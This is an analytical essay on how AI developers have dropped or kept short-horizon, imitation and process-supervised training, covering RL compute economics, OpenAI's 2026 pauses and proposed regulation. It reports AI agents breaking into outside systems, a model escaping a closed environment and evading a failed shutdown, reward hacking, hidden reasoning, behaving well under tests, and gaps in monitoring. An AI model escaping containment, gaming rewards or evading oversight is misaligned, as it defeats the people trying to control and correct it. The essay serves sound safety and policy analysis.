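GPT-4.5 is rough evidence of what a model can do without large-scale RL, because OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pretraining. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. But Claude 3.6 Sonnet came out before Anthropic's first reasoning model, so a lack of large-scale RL cannot fully explain GPT-4.5's weakness. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, though chip shortages made another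 large pretraining run impractical at the time.

### Is RL a poor use of compute?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that RL's gains have required little compute only because developers started with so little RL. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published for o1, which plot accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

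Ord combines this with other researchers' estimates that 100 times as much pretraining compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, six instead of three, so making one such jump through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute.

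Early increases in RL compute were affordable because RL started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that RL is inefficient because it gives a model so little to learn from. Each token late in pretraining provides about 3 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per episode, however long. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a bit about whether it succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

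Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of RL's benefit, but disputes how poor the returns are. OpenAI's charts have few points and no absolute compute figures, and developers had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of their costs. In one study at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope of the RL curve. If a better algorithm did the same for OpenAI's curve, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute, the same multiple as for inference, instead of 10,000 times.

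Epoch AI also expects long reasoning to get cheaper. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third.

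The effect of limiting RL compute on capability depends on which RL curve is right. Suppose a developer that uses equal compute for pretraining and RL has to cap RL at a tenth of pretraining. If it moves the spare compute into pretraining, RL shrinks 5.5-fold and pretraining grows 1.8-fold. At Ord's rates, the RL cut is equivalent to having 2.3 times less inference compute and the extra pretraining is equivalent to having 2.5 times more, so the developer roughly breaks even. With the steeper RL curve, the cut is equivalent to having 5.5 times less inference compute, and the model would need about 2.2 times as much inference compute as before to make up the difference.

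The rates behind this calculation are rough, and one of the estimates for pretraining comes from programs that play board games. They also can't be used to predict what happens without any RL, because RL taught models to make good use of long reasoning. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, Ord found that the reasoning model could use chains of thought about 30 times as long as its predecessor's. Epoch AI adds that RL has made some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute could previously achieve. If Ord is roughly right, capping RL would reduce capability much less than RL's recent record suggests, but giving it up could still reduce capability a great deal.

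### The price of judging steps

OpenAI's PRM800K contains about 800,000 step labels. If each label had taken a minute and labellers had cost $30 an hour, the total would have been about $400,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

Long software tasks would need far more labels. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. With 16 attempts at each task and 100 actions per attempt, people would have to judge about 39 million actions in a single pass through the tasks. At a minute each, this would take about 330 people a year and cost about $20 million. Most changes to a large program also take longer than a minute to judge. Other models would therefore have to do most of the judging, which would replace the labour cost with a computing cost and bring back the risk that the agent learns to fool its grader.

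Rewarding results also costs money. Kourabi and Patel report that developers pay about $20,000 for a copy of a website where agents can practise, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million. But developers can reuse the copies to train later models, while labels on one model's steps become less useful as the next model makes different mistakes.

Better results might offset some of the drawbacks of process supervision, and step labels did beat answer labels in Lightman and colleagues' work on competition maths. Ord's point about information may explain why, since an overseer who passes or fails each of 100 steps can provide up to 100 bits, while a final test provides one. In maths, process supervision therefore has almost no measured capability loss and sometimes improves results, leaving aside the expense of the labels. Its effect on capability in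 long agent tasks is unknown, because the step-level methods for agents described earlier all use the final result.

### When the restricted model might be better

Capability comparisons usually count hacks as successes. If an agent trained on results passes 80% of its tests, but a tenth of those passes are hacks, it has done 72% of the work properly. A restricted agent that passes 75% without hacking is more useful, even though it scores lower on the benchmark. In MONA's coding experiment, an extreme case, the agent with the lower measured reward wrote the programs that worked.

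RL on a narrow set of tasks can also damage other abilities. In Karan and Du's experiments, RL on maths left Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, no better at competition maths and cut its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. That may reflect a poor training run more than a general rule. Ord notes a similar problem in DeepMind's early Atari agents, where learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. He suspects that as developers rely more on RL, models will gain less in areas they weren't trained on. If so, benchmarks on the trained skills will overstate what a developer loses by limiting RL.

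Keeping these features is most likely to improve capability where tests are weak and leave out things users care about, and least likely to do so where a program can check exactly what the user wants.

### What could a restricted method have reached by late 2026?

As of December 2026, RL-trained models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved major open problems in mathematics. Any estimate of the capability lost by keeping short horizons, imitation and process supervision has to account for these achievements.

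DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results suggest that process supervision could plausibly have produced many of the proofs. A short horizon would not necessarily have prevented them either, because a proof written in one go counts as a single step under MONA. A short horizon would reduce capability more in a long research project where an overseer approves each stage, since a strange construction might turn out to be useful only much later, as AlphaGo's move did. Giving up outcome rewards also adds the least safety in mathematics, because a formal proof checker can confirm that a surprising proof is correct.

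Pure imitation would probably have struggled more with open problems, since nobody has written a solution to copy. A base model might still combine known methods in a new way, and a proof checker could identify the rare success. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, a million attempts would have a 63% chance of producing a proof. At one in a billion, the same million attempts would almost certainly fail. RL can make rare successes common, so it may determine whether a proof can be found in a practical number of attempts, even if it adds no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense.

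The effect on day-long software tasks is harder to predict. An experienced engineer would recognise most of the steps as sensible, so an agent trained on approval might do much of the work without any surprising strategies. But its overseer would have to judge hundreds of actions in unfamiliar code, and an imitator's small mistakes would build up over the day. Distillation from an unrestricted agent would help, but it relies on the training that the developer wanted to avoid. On present evidence, a model trained under all three restrictions would probably have fallen well short of the best software agents of 2026.

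The most useful test would compare two frontier models trained with equal compute, one with the restrictions and one without. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Zhai and colleagues came close to this design by training on the same problems, but they used one small model and short searches. A proper test would count the compute each model uses to answer as well as to train, since longer reasoning can make up for less RL. It would also need tests that neither model had seen, and people to judge the quality of the work. Adding a third and fourth model with only some of the restrictions would help show which ones reduce capability.

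## Has any developer kept these features under commercial pressure?

No large developer appears to have kept all three features, and most have moved further away from them since 2024. Some have adopted narrower restrictions, such as not basing rewards on a model's written reasoning. But developers publish little about how they train their models, so in several cases outsiders have found no sign of a feature but can't rule it out.

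### RL's share of the compute

RL on checkable answers started small, as the tuning of InstructGPT had. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to raise their spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

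A few developers have since published figures.

| Model | Source of the figure | Compute compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek | About 5% of the chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI, before DeepSeek published its figure | About 20% of the operations |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Roughly equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | DeepSeek | More than 10%, for all training after pretraining |
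| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Cursor | More than 100%, for all training after pretraining |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it had run RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, but gave no exact ratio. Cursor sells a code editor, and it made Composer 1.5 by running 20 times as much RL on the base model of its previous version. Its figure is a poor guide to general-purpose models, because Cursor was specialising a model for one kind of work.

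By these figures, Grok 4 no longer got most of its training from imitation, while DeepSeek's models still did. But RL can have a large effect even when its share of compute is small. The DeepSeek model that skipped fine-tuning on human examples made its large gains in maths through RL that used only about 4% as many chip-hours as pretraining. A rule that kept RL below a tenth of pretraining compute would have allowed that run.

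OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute for any reasoning model. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3's reasoning as for o1's, which shows how fast its RL was growing but not how large it was relative to pretraining.

### Longer tasks and a market in places to practise

Training episodes are now far longer than the single replies of 2022. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When staff began using it, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

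OpenAI blamed the model's persistence, since a model that keeps working on a problem has more opportunities to do something unwanted. People who favour short horizons have the same worry. But OpenAI chose to supervise long tasks more closely and did not announce a plan to shorten episodes or the horizon.

Developers have also spent heavily on environments, the simulated workplaces and copies of websites where agents practise. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Most environments come with a program or rubric that scores the finished task, so buying them is an investment in outcome-based training. These purchases somewhat support Ought's warning that such training would be hard to move away from.

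### Ought's product survived, but not as a way of training models

Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that searches for and summarises scientific papers, to show that process supervision could work in a real product. Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and raised money from investors. It still divides a literature review into stages, such as finding papers, screening them and extracting data from those that pass. Users can inspect each stage and see the passage that supports an answer.

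This is probably the clearest case of a developer keeping process supervision under commercial pressure. Users of a literature review want to see why the system left out a study, so the visible steps are part of what they pay for. A customer who orders a working program may care much less about how the agent wrote it.

But Elicit supervises how its product combines language models, and it relies heavily on models from other companies. Those companies control the training and now use large amounts of outcome-based RL. Elicit can stop a model from skipping a stage of the review, but it can't remove habits the model learned in training. Ought had hoped that process-based systems would become an alternative to outcome-based ones, but Elicit has become a process-based system built on top of them.

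### Anthropic's early interest in process-oriented learning

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) listed "process-oriented learning" among its main research directions. The company compared it to learning from a coach, who corrects a student's method during practice and may not care much whether the student wins. It gave three reasons to expect safer systems:

1. People would continue to understand the steps, because a system would have to justify a step to them before they encouraged it.
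2. Training would not reward success by harmful or incomprehensible means.
3. People, or models standing in for them, could mark down steps such as deceiving someone or acquiring resources.

Anthropic went further than most advocates when it suggested that "limiting AI training to process-oriented learning" might be the simplest remedy for many problems with advanced AI. It thought this might also be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It also wanted to learn when problems arise in training that mixes process and outcome rewards.

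Anthropic appears to have made no later statement showing that this idea governs Claude's training, and there is good evidence that the company did not limit training in this way. The coding tasks in its 2025 study of cheating came from its real training and rewarded a model for passing tests. Some of Claude's training may still reward sound steps, alongside the documents and examples that explain the values Anthropic wants Claude to hold, but the company hasn't published enough detail to tell.

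Anthropic had made the strongest public case of any developer for restricting training to processes, but it went on to train on results too, and it doesn't appear to have explained why. This did not break a promise, since Anthropic had described its research plans in 2023 as short-term bets that it was prepared to change.

### OpenAI's step labels and what came after

OpenAI published "Let's Verify Step by Step", its paper on step labels, in May 2023 and released the dataset. Sixteen months later it turned to large-scale RL with o1. Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, also worked on o1.

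The public record shows only that OpenAI scaled up RL, though people often describe this as abandoning process supervision. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI said the model learned to recognise its mistakes and try different approaches, but didn't say whether the rewards came from final answers, from a grader of steps, or from both. Later models may use step scores in some of their training, but those scores may depend on the final result.

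Lightman and colleagues argued that developers would readily adopt process supervision because it was both safer and more effective. They found the performance advantage when using it to choose among finished solutions to maths problems. That advantage may have disappeared once developers could run RL directly against an answer checker, which uses almost no compute per attempt. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for dropping step graders, but OpenAI hasn't given its reasons.

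### Google DeepMind advises against using MONA for now

Google DeepMind is the only large developer known to have built and tested a method for short-horizon training of language models. Farquhar and colleagues, who built it, recommended that nobody use it yet. They judged in January 2025 that agents were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the likely loss of performance. They expected people to notice and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe.

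They also said their advice would change if developers could no longer count on detecting the important hacks, or on correcting the ones they found, because MONA may then become necessary. They singled out models that look capable of copying themselves, because a model running in many places may be impractical to correct. A model might also resist correction. Even then, they regarded MONA as only part of what a developer would need.

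Some of Farquhar and colleagues' reasons have weakened since then. Agents now work for a day or more, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such uses are now harder to call low-stakes. But people found and responded to these incidents before they caused a catastrophe, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. Their conditions are closer to being met after these incidents, but not clearly met.

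DeepMind has kept MONA in its research plans but does not appear to have announced that it trains any Gemini model with it. Its April 2025 paper on AGI safety, led by Rohin Shah, includes MONA among the methods that could help keep an agent's long-term plans understandable to people. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, relies on thresholds, tests and monitoring and doesn't require a short horizon. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 described more compute for RL and environments that require several actions and tool use.

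### "No adoption found" and "shown not to be used"

These findings support different conclusions about different developers. Some have published facts that rule out a feature. Others have published nothing either way.

| Developer | What its publications show | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large-scale RL and training for long-running tasks | RL's share of compute, how far back a later reward reaches, and whether any rewards score steps |
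| Anthropic | RL on coding tasks that rewards passing tests | RL's share of compute, its horizons, and whether any rewards score steps |
| Google DeepMind | RL on checkable results and on tasks with several actions | RL's share of compute and its horizons |
| DeepSeek | No learned grader of steps or answers for maths, code and logic in R1 | The full mix of rewards in its later agents |
| xAI | About as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4 | Its horizons, and whether any rewards score steps |

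The evidence that developers have not kept these features is strongest for a complete ban on outcome-based RL, since every company in the table uses such training or very probably does. It is weakest for short horizons, because even a 24-hour task doesn't prove that a reward at the end reinforces the first action. That is still likely, since ordinary methods spread the final reward over the whole attempt, and a developer that had found a way to judge hundreds of actions in advance would have good reason to publicise it.

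### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. These pauses are the best evidence of what a leading developer changes when it accepts that its training has become dangerous.

OpenAI announced the first on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face and by Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, a threshold in its own safety policy.

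The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a gap in the network controls and used it to question an outside chatbot. Most of the details below come from Zinner's *What Would It Take to Restart?* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report at length, and from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

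| | August | September to October |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run stayed on hold | Training, tests and any use of tools by the most capable models |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | A research model reached the internet from a closed environment |
| Security and monitoring | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a rule for pausing suspicious runs | Extra network controls, attacks by OpenAI's own agents to find gaps, and no internet access |
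| Training | Better reward models and more training against unsafe behaviour | The model involved did not resume; OpenAI planned a new run with further alignment work |

Most of the changes concerned containment and monitoring. Under the August rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. By that estimate, a developer with a fixed compute budget could generate about 17% less text for training.

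OpenAI changed its training as well as its security. It applied more of its alignment methods during RL, trained models to be more honest about their actions, and improved the reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour and attempts to exploit a grader. But it kept the general method and did not announce shorter horizons, rewards for sound steps or a lasting limit on RL.

The MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to combine full-horizon RL with a reward that works like a monitor unless they are willing to accept hidden reasoning. OpenAI's better reward models may catch enough bad behaviour to make hidden reasoning unlikely, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the horizon of these runs. Still, a developer following the paper's advice would have considered a shorter horizon at this point.

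In the September incident, OpenAI reported that its "existing reward signal already correctly penalized this behavior", yet the model did it anyway, which complicates the case for any remedy based on rewards. A penalty makes an action less likely in future attempts and may take many examples to work. The model may also have learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles because doing so earned reward on other tasks. An overseer who scored each step would presumably have penalised the search for a gap too, and that might not have prevented it either. The incident suggests that a developer needs to know how a tendency arose as well as whether the reward now penalises it.

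The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its closed environments. BNN Bloomberg reported that these agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October. In a separate pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

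Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier RL run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. A safety case could include an argument about the horizon or the kind of reward, and a reviewer could ask for one, but the guidelines OpenAI published in September are about technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

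OpenAI came closest to limiting RL itself in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run while it trained smaller models and gathered evidence about their behaviour. This resembles the proposal to keep RL small, but OpenAI presented the delay as preparation for the large run, which it intended to start once the evidence was good enough.

### Keeping the chain of thought out of training

Developers have been more willing to restrict which parts of a model's output affect its reward. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it might want to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and therefore could not train the model's reasoning to follow company policies or please users. This approach keeps outcome-based RL but is meant to prevent it from teaching the model to write acceptable-looking thoughts.

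In practice, OpenAI does use imitation to shape its models' reasoning. Its deliberative alignment method first fine-tunes a model on examples in which the reasoning refers to safety rules. It then uses RL but hides the chain of thought from the model that judges safety, which avoids rewarding the reasoning itself.

In August 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was still describing a policy of this kind. He told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The policy matters more now that OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading that reasoning. But Pachocki was describing an aim, and outsiders can't check how well the training meets it.

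A developer can easily break such a rule by accident, as Anthropic did. In April 2026 it disclosed that an error had let the code that calculates rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic found it. It is hard to know how much this changed the models' reasoning, because the code may have read the text without favouring any particular thoughts.

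This restriction probably spread further than the others because developers give up less by adopting it. They can hide a model's reasoning from the grader and still train on every result. The restriction also suited OpenAI's commercial interests. The company kept o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, and a developer that doesn't show reasoning to customers has less need to train it to be polite or tidy.

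### LawZero works outside the market

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates how likely a statement is to be true, but doesn't act in the world or pursue goals. One planned use is to block actions proposed by another company's agent if the system judges them too likely to cause harm.

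The plan shares the aim of removing rewards for results in the world, but it differs from ordinary imitation. Bengio and his co-authors, who include Michael Cohen, worry that a model trained to imitate people will pick up their wish to survive and their willingness to deceive. They want the system to treat human writing as evidence about why people write what they do, rather than as behaviour to copy.

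Donors have paid for LawZero's research on a different kind of AI, but that doesn't establish whether a company could afford to adopt one. LawZero's starting budget was about 3% of what Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in a year. It doesn't appear to have released a Scientist AI comparable in ability to the leading commercial models. If LawZero builds a system that checks other companies' agents, those companies could use it without changing how they train the agents.

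### Why developers have not accepted the cost

A developer that restricts its training bears the whole loss in capability, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to others. Customers also can't easily see what they gain, because benchmarks usually count hacks as successes.

Uncertain evidence makes short horizons and step rewards even harder to justify under commercial pressure. Nobody has shown at frontier scale that either makes a model safer, and the researchers who built MONA advise against using it now. An executive who adopted it would accept a definite loss for a benefit that might never appear. Monitoring is easier to justify because staff can count the incidents it catches.

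Companies concerned about safety can argue that their research depends on staying competitive. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many safety problems can only be studied on the most capable models, and that too much caution could leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The argument has some force, since most of the experiments on these features used models too small to settle the question. But a company could also use it to reject almost any restriction that its rivals don't accept.

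Anthropic's own commitments show the effect. In the same statement, it said it planned to promise publicly to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. It made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise that it would pause even if other companies kept training. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

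Anthropic's old commitment was a promise to pause, and it did not cover horizons or step rewards. Such a promise does not hold a company back until a dangerous model arrives, whereas a restriction on training would reduce performance from the first day. If Anthropic found the promise too burdensome to keep alone, it is unlikely to accept the restriction alone.

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can choose to delay its research despite competition. In its August statement, the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". TIME's Alex Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that safety mattered more than any company's momentum, in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi.

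OpenAI also had more immediate reasons to act. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the Senate was investigating. A pause dealt with a visible problem and was temporary, so the company could later return to the same kind of training with better safeguards. A shorter horizon would have kept reducing performance even after public attention had faded.

Anthropic did not have to make the same choice in public, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accidentally given those models internet access, so they had not technically escaped. Both incidents encouraged companies to look first at network controls, because a missing or faulty control was the most obvious thing to fix.

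The suppliers have similar interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an interview quoted by Zinner that he wanted AI laboratories to get more compute and use it for evaluation and alignment. He would not be surprised if testing meant that a model took ten times as much compute to develop. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because it would sell the extra chips, though Huang may be right about the need for testing.

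Developers could reduce the competitive disadvantage of a restriction by accepting it together. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman supported him. According to TechSpot, this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

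## Could laws or agreements make developers keep them?

A developer may not keep using these methods for long while its rivals gain by dropping them. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage, but it would also make cheating more rewarding, because a developer that secretly broke the rule would compete against rivals that were following it. The rule would therefore help only if someone could check that developers were complying.

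Companies could try to agree on a rule themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume once they have analysed the danger and taken precautions. But competitors that agree to slow down risk antitrust claims, like the lawsuit that followed Amodei's call. A law would largely avoid that problem and bind companies that never wanted to agree. US senator Adam Schiff similarly argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should make all AI companies accept independent monitors.

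### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) is the closest thing to a legal version of the short-horizon and imitation proposals. It proposes that governments forbid anyone to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". It defines such an agent as "an algorithm designed to produce plans" that prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

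RL agents trained on long tasks are the main example. The definition would presumably exclude an agent that optimizes only over a short episode, or a model that only imitates people.

Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A very advanced RL agent would be good at maximising its reward, and maximising it fully means removing anything that might later interrupt it, including people. Some long-term planners might be harmless or even excellent, but Cohen said nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but would choose not to.

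He also thinks testing can't settle the matter. Giving the agent a real chance to escape is too dangerous, and an agent that sees through a fake one will behave well to pass. Even hundreds of papers showing that fake chances work on weaker agents would give no evidence about agents that recognise them. This argument is more persuasive now that models often mention being tested.

Under Cohen's plan, regulators would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the compute and type of training needed to produce them. Nobody would be allowed to build a long-term planner with that much compute. Regulators would relax the ban as researchers learned to make such agents safe. The *Science* article also proposes mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. To be useful, the reports would at least have to state how much compute a training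 run used and what the developer trained the model to do.

Before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments to ban these agents until someone proves them safe. No government appears to have banned them.

### Objections to the ban

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out that the *Science* article names training compute as the only specific test for the ban and gives no threshold. In the interview, Cohen suggested ten to the power of "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something", which leaves a very wide range. Osogami also objects that a limit on training compute misses the compute agents use while answering, which gives them much of their reasoning ability.

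Cohen accepts that the ban would prohibit some harmless systems. He doesn't expect anyone to draw a tight boundary soon and thinks it would be too risky for governments to wait for one. He would exempt systems that are basically pure imitations of people, and in 2024 he could still describe chat models as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from human text. The frontier models of 2026 have had far more RL and would probably not qualify for the exemption, so a low threshold could ban most of the products developers now sell.

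Others object to regulating the technology itself and would regulate only its uses, which they say leaves developers free to experiment. People who would regulate models say that doing so puts the burden on a few developers and leaves users free. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) set out both sides. A rule about training methods restricts experiments more directly than most rules about models do. But a rule about uses would come too late for some dangers, because models can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

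A ban in one country could also move the work elsewhere. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* predicted that people would build agents illegally or from places without such a law. To address this, Cohen proposes treaties with steps to verify compliance, or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. A rule about training methods would be harder to verify than a limit on total compute, because developers can use the same chips for pretraining and RL.

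### A cap on RL's share of compute

A narrower law could leave long-term planning alone and limit RL to 10% of the compute used to train a model. Suppose pretraining takes 5×10²⁵ operations, a little more than the 4×10²⁵ that Osogami estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model. If R is the compute for RL, the rule requires

R ≤ 0.1 × (5×10²⁵ + R)

so R can be at most 5×10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 5.6×10²⁴ operations. If the developer doubles pretraining, it may double RL too. The rule therefore limits the mix, but not the total amount of RL.

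The law would also have to specify which operations count toward the cap. A model uses roughly 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it. If the law counted only the operations used for learning, a developer that trained the model on every attempt could do a third more RL under the same cap.

Distillation creates a much bigger gap. Suppose a developer pretrains a small teacher model with 5×10²⁴ operations and then gives it 2×10²⁵ operations of RL, so that RL makes up 80% of its training. The teacher may be exempt from the cap because it is below the law's size limit, is never released, or belongs to a company abroad. If it has 100 billion parameters, it can then write a trillion tokens of worked solutions and records of long tasks with about 2×10²³ operations.

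The developer adds this text to the pretraining data for a new model, uses 5×10²⁵ operations to pretrain it, and runs no RL on it. The new model's RL share is 0%, so it satisfies the rule. But it has learned to imitate an agent that got most of its training from outcome rewards, which defeats the rule's purpose.

Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the training of every model that supplied text. The total would be 7.5×10²⁵ operations, of which 2×10²⁵, or about 27%, were RL. But developers often can't tell which model, if any, wrote the text they collect from the web. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much of a teacher's RL to count when the teacher wrote only a small part of the text.

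A developer can even do without a separate teacher by having a model attempt each problem 16 times, deleting the failed attempts, and training the model to predict the rest. Formally, this is fine-tuning on examples, but it rewards results much as RL does. A law could define RL as any training in which a score determines what the model learns from, but that definition would also cover scoring web pages to remove harmful ones, as Maini and colleagues did to make a model safer.

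### A cap on episode length

A law could instead cap each training episode at, say, 100 actions. The choice of unit matters, because a cap on actions would not limit very long reasoning within a single reply, while a cap of 10,000 tokens would have ruled out training the first reasoning models.

Developers could obey the cap and still train on long tasks by cutting them into pieces. Suppose a task takes 1,000 actions, and the developer splits it into ten episodes that each start from where the last one stopped. A second model, trained on finished tasks, estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed. If an episode raises the estimate from 40% to 55%, the agent earns 0.15. Over the ten episodes, these rewards add up to

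final estimate − first estimate

If the developer replaces the final estimate with the actual result, the total reward depends only on that result and the starting estimate. Training then reinforces early actions for their expected effect on the final result, even though every episode is short. A law to prevent this would have to regulate how graders make their forecasts as well as the length of episodes. It might then accidentally ban MONA, which also relies on forecasts.

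Osogami proposes limiting how agents operate, regardless of how developers trained them. His rule lets an agent take T actions in a row without human involvement if experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers couldn't avoid the rule through distillation, and inspectors could check compliance from an agent's logs. However, one action might start a program that does a thousand things, so the rule would need a careful definition of an action. It would also restrict the long unattended tasks that customers now pay for, and it wouldn't stop training from rewarding hacks.

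### A ban on outcome-based reward in named domains

The third possible rule would forbid result-based rewards only where they seem most dangerous, such as in running a business, persuading people or attacking computer systems. Developers could still use them in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. In the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, the author similarly ranks RL for achieving things in the real world as much more dangerous than RL for solving mathematical problems.

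Inspectors could check much of a developer's compliance directly by reading the programs that score tasks. They wouldn't have to read them all. If 2% of a developer's environments broke the rule, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did. This works only if the developer hands over a complete list of its environments.

A rule requiring these methods would be hard to word. A ban on rewarding final results would not cover step scores calculated from those results, as in Math-Shepherd, or graders trained on past results. The essay's distinction between RLHF and open-ended RL doesn't help much, because it depends on the developer's purpose, and one training run can serve several purposes. Domains also overlap, since an agent that learns to make programs pass their tests is learning skills it could use to attack a computer system.

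This rule fits the safety argument best of the three, because it restricts outcome rewards where people are least able to judge the result. The cap on RL compute is the easiest to write, but also the easiest to satisfy without changing much.

### What inspectors would need to see

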